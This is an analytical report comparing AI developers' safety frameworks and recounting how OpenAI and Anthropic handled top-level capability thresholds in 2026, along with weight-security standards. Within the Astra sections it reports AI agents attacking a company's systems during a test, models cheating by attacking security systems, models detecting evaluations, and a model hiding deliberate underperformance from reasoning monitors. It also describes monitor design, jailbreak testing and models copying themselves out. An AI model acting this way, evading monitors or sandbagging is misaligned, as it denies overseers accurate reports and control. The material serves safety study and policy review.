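In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had referred to significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, but it requires more help from the model, which must replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world throughout the weapon's design and use.

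The threshold for automated research was even harder to write. In version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

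Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, for a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). At double speed, they would improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

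Under this definition, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed down enough to keep the overall rate the same. The company reasons that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. The words "or expect" mattered because Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on a forecast.

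### OpenAI's rule to halt at Critical

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) used four risk levels, from low to critical, and scored each model before and after adding safeguards. The company could continue developing a model only if its score with safeguards was "high" or below. A model rated critical before safeguards could therefore still be developed if tests showed that the safeguards reduced its risk to high or below.

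OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dropped the two lowest levels and now applies its thresholds to a model's abilities. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework has a Critical threshold in three areas:

- In biology and chemistry, the model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish with connected equipment and no human help.
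- In cybersecurity, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.
- In AI self-improvement, it works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

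In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but does not define the Critical standard.

The word "specified" weakens this rule because, taken alone, it lets the company end the halt by writing a document. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a document alone should not be enough. But OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are adequate. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding had a similar weakness, since it ended once the government adopted a new policy.

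The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than a simple exception for competition, but remaining more protective than a careless competitor may require little. It is also unclear whether the clause would allow OpenAI to lift the halt.

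OpenAI's revisions made the critical level much easier to reach in cybersecurity but harder to reach in biology. In 2023, the cybersecurity definition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, or to invent and carry out new attacks. The 2025 version replaced "all software projects" with many well-protected critical systems. In biology, OpenAI removed a condition that made a model critical if it could help anyone at all make a known weapon.

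OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached that threshold. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a separate framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress.

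### Google DeepMind, Meta and a Chinese laboratory

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no single top level. It sets critical capability levels for different dangers and recommends a security level for each, using RAND's scale. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, it recommends SL4, the second-strictest level. SL4 is an outcome standard, meaning that it specifies how strong an attacker the defences must withstand and lets engineers choose the methods.

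Google DeepMind had no equivalent standard for the most worrying kind of misalignment. At the higher of its two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, a model could undermine human control without being reliably detected, even if people monitored its outputs. The company said safeguards for this level needed further research. It also regarded its security recommendations as advice for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them would depend partly on what other developers did. Anthropic took much the same position in 2026.

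Meta defined its highest level differently in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It classified a model as critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk enough in the planned use. Meta would then stop developing the model and limit access to a small number of experts. By definition, no adequate safeguard exists for a model at this level, so the framework did not omit one by mistake. The disadvantage is that Meta could keep a model out of the level by deciding that its safeguards were good enough.

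In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled use. If a model crosses a red line, its risk is unacceptable and the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Like Meta's top level, the red zone has an instruction to stop instead of a list of safeguards.

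### What the European Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable tiers for certain serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. For each risk, at least one tier must be above the level of the company's current model. The company must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

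A row with only an ellipsis, like the one for ASL-5 in 2023, would not satisfy this rule. A short outline might, because the Code does not require detailed engineering plans. It also requires a company to describe only one tier that its models have not reached, so the company can wait until a model enters that tier before describing the next. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy do not necessarily change what it must do under European law.

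The table compares how the different frameworks handle their highest levels. For Google DeepMind, it shows the level with the least developed safeguards.

| Framework | Highest level | Trigger | Safeguards specified? | Default if none exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-4 | Substantial help to state weapons programmes, or dramatically faster AI progress | Only an aim for security | Describe them before training or deploying the model |
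| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated research | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Results that a safety argument should establish | Delay in two competitive situations, otherwise at the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | A new kind of threat in one of three areas | No | Halt development until specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Instrumental reasoning level 2 | Model could undermine human control despite monitoring | No, left to research | No automatic halt |
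| Meta, February 2025 | Critical | Model uniquely enables a catastrophe and the risk cannot be reduced enough | None would be adequate | Stop development and restrict access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Red zone | Model crosses a line for unacceptable risk | None that permits normal use | Suspend deployment, development or both |

### Should developers leave the top level blank?

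The best argument for leaving a level blank is that an early list of safeguards would probably be wrong. Several of Anthropic's detailed rules lasted only about a year. OpenAI defined a critical level for persuasion in 2023 and removed the whole category in 2025. A wrong list can also divert effort from better protection, as the pressure steps between rooms in BSL-4 laboratories may have done.

Waiting also gives developers better information, because once a model exists they can test it and design safeguards for its particular abilities. In 2023, nobody could have known how companies would use AI agents inside their own systems three years later, or which controls those agents would need.

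The main objection to leaving a level blank is that it commits the company to nothing, so engineers have no target and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has fallen short. Anthropic described ASL-3 in 2023 and says that the requirement pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous requests and answers before it activated the level in 2025. The empty row for ASL-4 could not have had that effect.

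Companies also tend to fill in blank levels at the worst time, when a powerful model is nearly ready. By then the company has already spent the money, competitors may be close, and its leaders know which safeguards they can afford. They may be tempted to define the standard as whatever they already have. Anthropic recognised this danger when it refused to write an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet, but it responded by removing the future levels. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework when Astra was close to the Critical level.

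Ill-judged early rules also do less harm than it may seem, provided that people can correct them. NIH, for example, later relaxed its 1976 prohibitions on genetic engineering. Once a company has published a demanding standard, it also has to explain any decision to weaken it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

On balance, the objection is stronger, but it supports specifying required results in advance more than it supports listing equipment. A developer can require that a model's weights be safe from theft even by a well-resourced state before it knows which locks or software will achieve this. The designers of the Mars sample facility worked from a similar target. But required results are harder to check than equipment lists, and reviewers can interpret a phrase such as "strong argument" very differently.

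An outcome standard therefore needs an outside reviewer to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a rule that work stops until the reviewer has decided. Anthropic thinks it would be best in the long term for third parties to determine which developers must provide safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. But it requires outside review of its own reports only in limited circumstances, and its leaders still decide whether to proceed.

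## What happened when AI models reached the top levels in 2026

Two AI developers reached the top of their own scales within about three months. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability, and it released the model on 3 September. In November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level, but the company stopped only some of the work. Anthropic's policy no longer required a halt.

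### From warning to release in four weeks

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of internal tests. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security around the Astra model and paused work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

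| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week training pause, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level |
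| 3 September | Released Astra to the public and reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for selected users |

In its statement of 1 September, OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident alone, not to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The measures that clearly followed from the Astra results were stricter security requirements, a pause in work that did not meet them, and closer monitoring.

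Those measures delayed research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August many Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold until they met the tougher standard. Ten days later, the large training run for future versions of Astra was under way again.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI found that Astra did much better than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several standard tests. But these tests alone could not show that Astra could attack well-protected real systems without human help, a capability required for the Critical level.

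Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5%, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

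The strongest evidence came from tests on widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the product's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke through a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

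Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

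Astra was therefore probably close to the threshold, and OpenAI could have defended a lower rating. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while its own experts reported success against one browser and one operating system. The framework supports the more cautious rating, because OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and someone with more time or better tools may get more out of it. OpenAI deserves credit for not waiting for clearer proof before applying its strictest rules.

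### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI had to guard against a criminal or hostile government using Astra to attack important systems, and against Astra attacking something without being asked to. The second danger exists inside the company before release, so at this level the framework requires safeguards during development.

For its own research, OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, isolated the computers that run code written by the model, and restricted their internet access. Each Astra model had to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it internally, and at first only a limited group could do so.

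Monitoring required the most ongoing resources. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal agents and its most advanced training runs, so it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to larger systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to stop the work. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

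To make misuse harder, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI chose attacks that had worked on earlier models. OpenAI generated half of the attacks with a model it had not used in training Astra, to test whether the improvement extended beyond the attacks Astra had trained on.

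A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI measured the model without the filters that also check requests and answers. Four outside companies tested the model with these filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added defences against them.

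OpenAI also tested whether Astra would launch attacks without being told to. It built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a model with no failures in such tests is not necessarily reliable everywhere.

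One reason for that warning is that Astra more often detects when it is being tested. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, its reasoning showed this in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The figures count only detection that appeared in the models' written reasoning, so they may be too low.

### The monitoring problem

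Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, which matters because monitoring is meant to catch problems that training fails to prevent. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

In one experiment, OpenAI told its models to answer questions badly and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. On a coding test, the first stage of the monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses caught about 2%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

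A model that hides its abilities could affect its risk rating as well as the safeguards. OpenAI decides a model's level by testing what it can do, so such a model could be rated too low. OpenAI still gave Astra the top rating, Critical, in cybersecurity, but it also relied on tests to conclude that the model was below Critical in biology.

Astra could hide simple things, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long, complicated reasoning. In another experiment, the models had to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while doing a programming task, and a monitor that could see everything they wrote and did always noticed. Astra hid its reasoning because researchers told it to, and OpenAI found that it respected security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol when it had no such instructions.

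The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, where evasion would matter most.

### What the restricted release restricted

OpenAI restricted certain functions of Astra, which it described as the most capable model it had ever released broadly. Ordinary users get a version that refuses most requests for help with developing attacks. OpenAI first opened the advanced functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

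In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. The version with Daybreak Blue completed 92% of them, but it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in another test covering all kinds of cybersecurity tasks, including ones outside the programme's purpose.

This resembles keeping smallpox virus in approved laboratories, in that only vetted people may do the most dangerous work. But smallpox researchers elsewhere don't have the virus, while everyone with access to Astra uses the same underlying model. The barrier is training and software that a clever user may get around.

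OpenAI also extended its monitoring to most outside use of Astra with tools. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so some harm may occur before the monitor intervenes. For certain requests made by other companies' software, it can issue a warning but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework called for a halt to Astra's development until the company had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI paused only part of the work. On 7 August it paused the activities that did not meet its new requirements, and on 18 August some training and tests were continuing because they met them. OpenAI had also restarted the large run for future versions four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

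Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would follow the framework and "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework required it to "halt" development.

A defender of OpenAI could say that the halt rule did not yet apply, because until 1 September the company only suspected that Astra was Critical. The framework calls for OpenAI to start work on safeguards before a formal decision if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection during development if the company forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI did both. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, it had decided which safeguards the model needed and had put them in place, so the condition for ending a halt was already met.

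A complete stop might also have been counterproductive, because researchers need to run a model to find out how dangerous it is and to train it to behave better. OpenAI moved its safety work to the more secure systems first, and it put off the largest run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. If the rule is meant to prevent dangerous work without protection, pausing only the unprotected work does that fairly well.

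This defence would let OpenAI avoid ever having to halt, because the company decides when to designate a model and can wait until the safeguards are ready. A rule meant for dangerous uncertainty should apply as soon as OpenAI can't rule out the danger. Biologists similarly keep a new agent that closely resembles a BSL-4 virus at BSL-4 until they have enough data to decide its level.

Some outside readers had expected the rule for the critical level to require more than a pause in selected activities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, summarised that rule as "do not train further" and added that the developer should ideally go back to an earlier version of the model. This is stricter than the framework's text, which lets work resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards.

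On balance, OpenAI acted on the purpose of its rule but did not follow the plain meaning of "halt further development". Its slowdown was costly and public. If it thought a partial pause was safer or more practical than a full one, it could have changed the rule beforehand and explained why, as it had said it expected to do before any model became Critical.

### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI has publicly described what it did for Astra, but it does not appear to have published a general standard for Critical models. It came closest in its statement of 1 September, where it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing the most serious attacks with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

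These are reasonable aims, but they don't specify how much protection is enough. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can say whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreak attempts is a success. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside commentary, had made the same complaint about the High level, objecting that a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any level of danger.

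OpenAI may have set pass marks, since its framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness. But the system card only summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, which the company's safety group and leaders used in approving the release. OpenAI withholds some details because attackers could use them. That is a good reason to withhold how a filter works, but a much weaker reason to withhold what proportion of attacks it must stop.

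OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the framework by early December either. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Safety*, the company's list of safety announcements, shows several new policies and products between 7 October and 9 November but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release as several layers of defence.

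On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which staff would write a structured safety argument before starting or continuing an advanced reinforcement learning training run. A colleague would write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer could veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and full safety cases as a long-term aspiration.

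At about the same time, OpenAI again paused training of its newest models after a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The company was evidently willing to stop when something went wrong. But a pause that its leaders choose in response to an incident gives outsiders less assurance than one that a rule requires before an incident happens.

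### Anthropic and the speed of its own research

OpenAI's system card also rated Astra on AI self-improvement, where it did not reach even the High level. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, still below the company's threshold. Two months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI mainly tested what one model could do, while Anthropic looked at how fast its models were improving overall.

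Anthropic's threshold depends on whether automation is doubling the speed of AI progress, or whether the company expects it to. Anthropic had not declared the threshold met when it published its risk report in August.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

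The difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no practical meaning, since two years of progress would take less than a week longer at 1.97 times the old speed than at double speed. The estimate of the earlier rate matters far more. If the true rate was 10% lower than the estimate, the same data would give a factor of about 2.2, and if it was 10% higher, about 1.8. AI may already have been speeding up research a little by 2025, which would make the earlier rate too high and the calculated acceleration too low.

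Anthropic did not have to settle this because it relied on a forecast. On 10 November it declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Using a forecast makes sense for this kind of danger because, if AI progress is accelerating, a company that waits for proof will have less time to respond once the proof arrives. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and a company under pressure could make a more convenient one. Anthropic's forecast led it to declare the threshold met sooner, so the suspicion that it chose a convenient forecast doesn't apply here.

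### What the threshold required of Anthropic

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training. Its own plans for this level were research, record-keeping, tests and public reports, and its promises to delay depended on what its competitors did.

Anthropic once required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, but it removed that requirement about nine months before it declared the new threshold met. The two thresholds were worded differently, so the old rule might not have applied on exactly the same day. But the change came early enough that Anthropic never had to choose between meeting the old standard and stopping.

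Anthropic's most visible response was its disclosure in a securities filing, an unusual place for a safety decision. American law can make a company liable to investors for misleading statements there, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the company's own policy in that way. But the law protects people who buy shares, and an accurate warning satisfies it even if the danger remains.

METR's main complaints were about evidence. Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful from the public version of the assessment, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own research. This is plausible, since competitors would value a detailed account of how AI accelerates a laboratory. But the removal also means that the public must trust METR's judgement on the most important point. Giving an outside group access to the private data is a reasonable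 compromise, provided the group can publish conclusions the company dislikes, as METR did.

METR had raised a more basic concern in October, when it reviewed the part of the risk report about misaligned models. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training.

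That reasoning is less reassuring once the research threshold is met. If risk is low because the models can't yet do enough harm, faster progress will remove that protection sooner. The case for low risk would then depend more on safeguards, the part METR trusted less. Anthropic has argued that stopping unilaterally could leave the field to less careful developers. Even if that is right, it justifies continuing in a competitive race but doesn't show that the safeguards are adequate.

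### Writing the standard when the model arrives

OpenAI's Critical level had an effect even though its safeguards were mostly unspecified. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, paused work on less secure systems and invited government agencies to test the model. It might have done some of this anyway after the Hugging Face incident, but a threshold written more than a year earlier gave staff an agreed reason to act before anyone had used Astra to cause harm.

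Waiting also let OpenAI learn from experience. When it wrote the framework in April 2025, it could not have designed a test around the Hugging Face incident, and it might not have known that a model's control over its written reasoning would become such an important weakness. A detailed list of safeguards from that time would probably have left out both.

OpenAI set the standard, built the safeguards and judged the result in the 25 days between its first warning and its statement that Astra was safe enough to release. Outside testers had the same deadline, and the UK AI Security Institute did not finish. If OpenAI had published the required results a year earlier, it could have used those weeks to check whether Astra met them. Instead, the only published measure of success was that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had never rated as Critical.

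Comparing a model with its predecessor is a poor way to measure risk at the top level. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, but it was also much better at attacking computers. The change in overall risk depends on both. If the new safeguards cut the chance of serious misuse to a fifth of what it was, but each case did ten times as much harm, the expected harm would double.

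Anthropic had a different difficulty, because it had to keep revising its description of the danger as well as its response. It last revised its threshold for automated research only four months before declaring that the threshold had been met. Revising a definition as evidence comes in is sensible, but people who define the terms of their own commitments can change what they are committed to without openly breaking a promise. There is little sign that Anthropic abused this freedom, since the November decision was inconvenient for it. By then, though, meeting the threshold had few immediate consequences.

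In biology, OpenAI still has a chance to set the standard for safeguards before a model reaches the Critical level. Astra scored below the Critical mark on all four of the company's new tests of biological design, although OpenAI admits that the marks were difficult to set and based most of them partly on a survey of 14 experts. It has held a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and is drawing up scenarios and a list of possible safeguards for a model that does reach that level. If OpenAI publishes what the safeguards must achieve before such a model exists, outsiders will be able to check its decision against a standard that the company did not write to fit the model.

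## Safeguards proposed for AI above the defined levels

Most proposals for protection beyond the defined AI safety levels involve making model weights much harder to steal, arguing case by case that a model is safe enough (a "safety case"), or limiting who may hold or use the model. Stronger security adds protection only against theft. A safety case can cover any kind of danger, but it is only as good as its evidence, which a capable model can influence. Limits on access have mostly just delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities, because other developers can train a similar model.

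### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND (2024) based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and senior employees of AI companies. It divided attackers into five groups by their resources, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and asked the experts which groups could use each one. Each security level is meant to stop the corresponding group.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
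|---|---|---|
| Attacks it should stop | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |
| Stored weights | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |
| People on site | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the weights | Supervision of everyone with access |
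| Suppliers | Audited hardware and approved software | In-house products or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a leading model are so large. If they fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware can't send more than 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 230 days, which gives the defenders a good chance to notice it.

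The slower connection can still carry roughly 25,000 word fragments a second, enough for a few hundred simultaneous conversations but far too few for a popular public service. The company could serve more people by building more sites, but each would hold another copy of the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would severely harm it and do little to stop theft.

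RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 because ordinary products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Developers would need new hardware that could run a model without letting anyone copy it. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, was not ready for everyday use. RAND had left out measures that required novel research, so the main obstacles were engineering, construction time and the need for help from national security agencies.

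The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state. A company could therefore implement every measure on the SL5 list and still not know whether it had SL5 security. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3.

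### Attempts to build SL5

In March 2025 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force began to work out how developers could reach SL5. By 2028 or 2029, it wants them to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of the standard, with contributions from security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

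The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer's research network has no connection to the internet. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the model weights, and each enclave must be in a single facility. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run in an enclave, so researchers can't try out new programs there. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks. The secure rooms block radio signals and normally have no windows, and two approved people must be present at all times.

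Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule on transfers might make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. They also found that current AI chips lack some of the protection needed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of their security, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attack. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype data centre with leading developers, according to a project description by the research programme MATS, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

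Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a smaller experiment, planned in February 2026, to simulate the company's main research work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, though its update gives no figure for that loss. It had done little on physical controls. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

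A second Anthropic project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check should reveal whether an intruder has secretly altered or replaced a model. A prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems, and the work has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) revised part of the 2024 assessment. It concluded that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for inference (running a trained model). The design uses devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. But the software is fixed and connections are limited, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in new data.

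*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 alone, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, most of the benefit goes to the public, and some of the necessary powers belong only to governments. It proposes shared funding, guaranteed purchases or shared facilities. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

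American government work is still at an early stage. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a separate government security framework for AI data centres. The task force may need much more than standards, because it doubts companies can screen staff well enough without classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.

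### What stronger security leaves unprotected

SL5 will probably arrive too late for the first models that need it. The task force wrote its draft mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its own threshold for automated research had been met, more than a year before the earliest target date for SL5.

A thief may not need the weights if they can get the know-how behind better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation. An isolated network does little to stop an engineer from taking it to a new employer. The task force also has no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, so it requires developers to isolate and screen incoming data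 while researchers look for a detection method.

Protecting a model from theft doesn't stop an approved user from doing harm with it, or the model from causing harm itself. The SL5 draft recognises that a model might try to copy itself out of the company, and many defences against spies would also help prevent this. The draft leaves measures designed specifically for that danger to a later version.

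A government that supplies the guards, clearances and buildings to protect a model could also gain considerable control over it. RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect model weights from their own country's intelligence services if those services operate at home.

Even so, SL5 strengthens protection against theft more than another pressure step would strengthen containment in a BSL-4 laboratory. Current AI companies are well below SL5, and each improvement closes a route that real attackers use. Developers still need a way to decide whether their safeguards against the other dangers are enough.

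### How a safety case works

Engineers in other industries settle that question with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases began formally in Britain and have spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start writing one when development begins and update it until they retire the system. They often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

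The main claim of a safety case has to name the system, its use and an acceptable level of risk. The writers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument. A list of controls shows whether staff have installed a filter, while a safety case must also explain why the filter is good enough.

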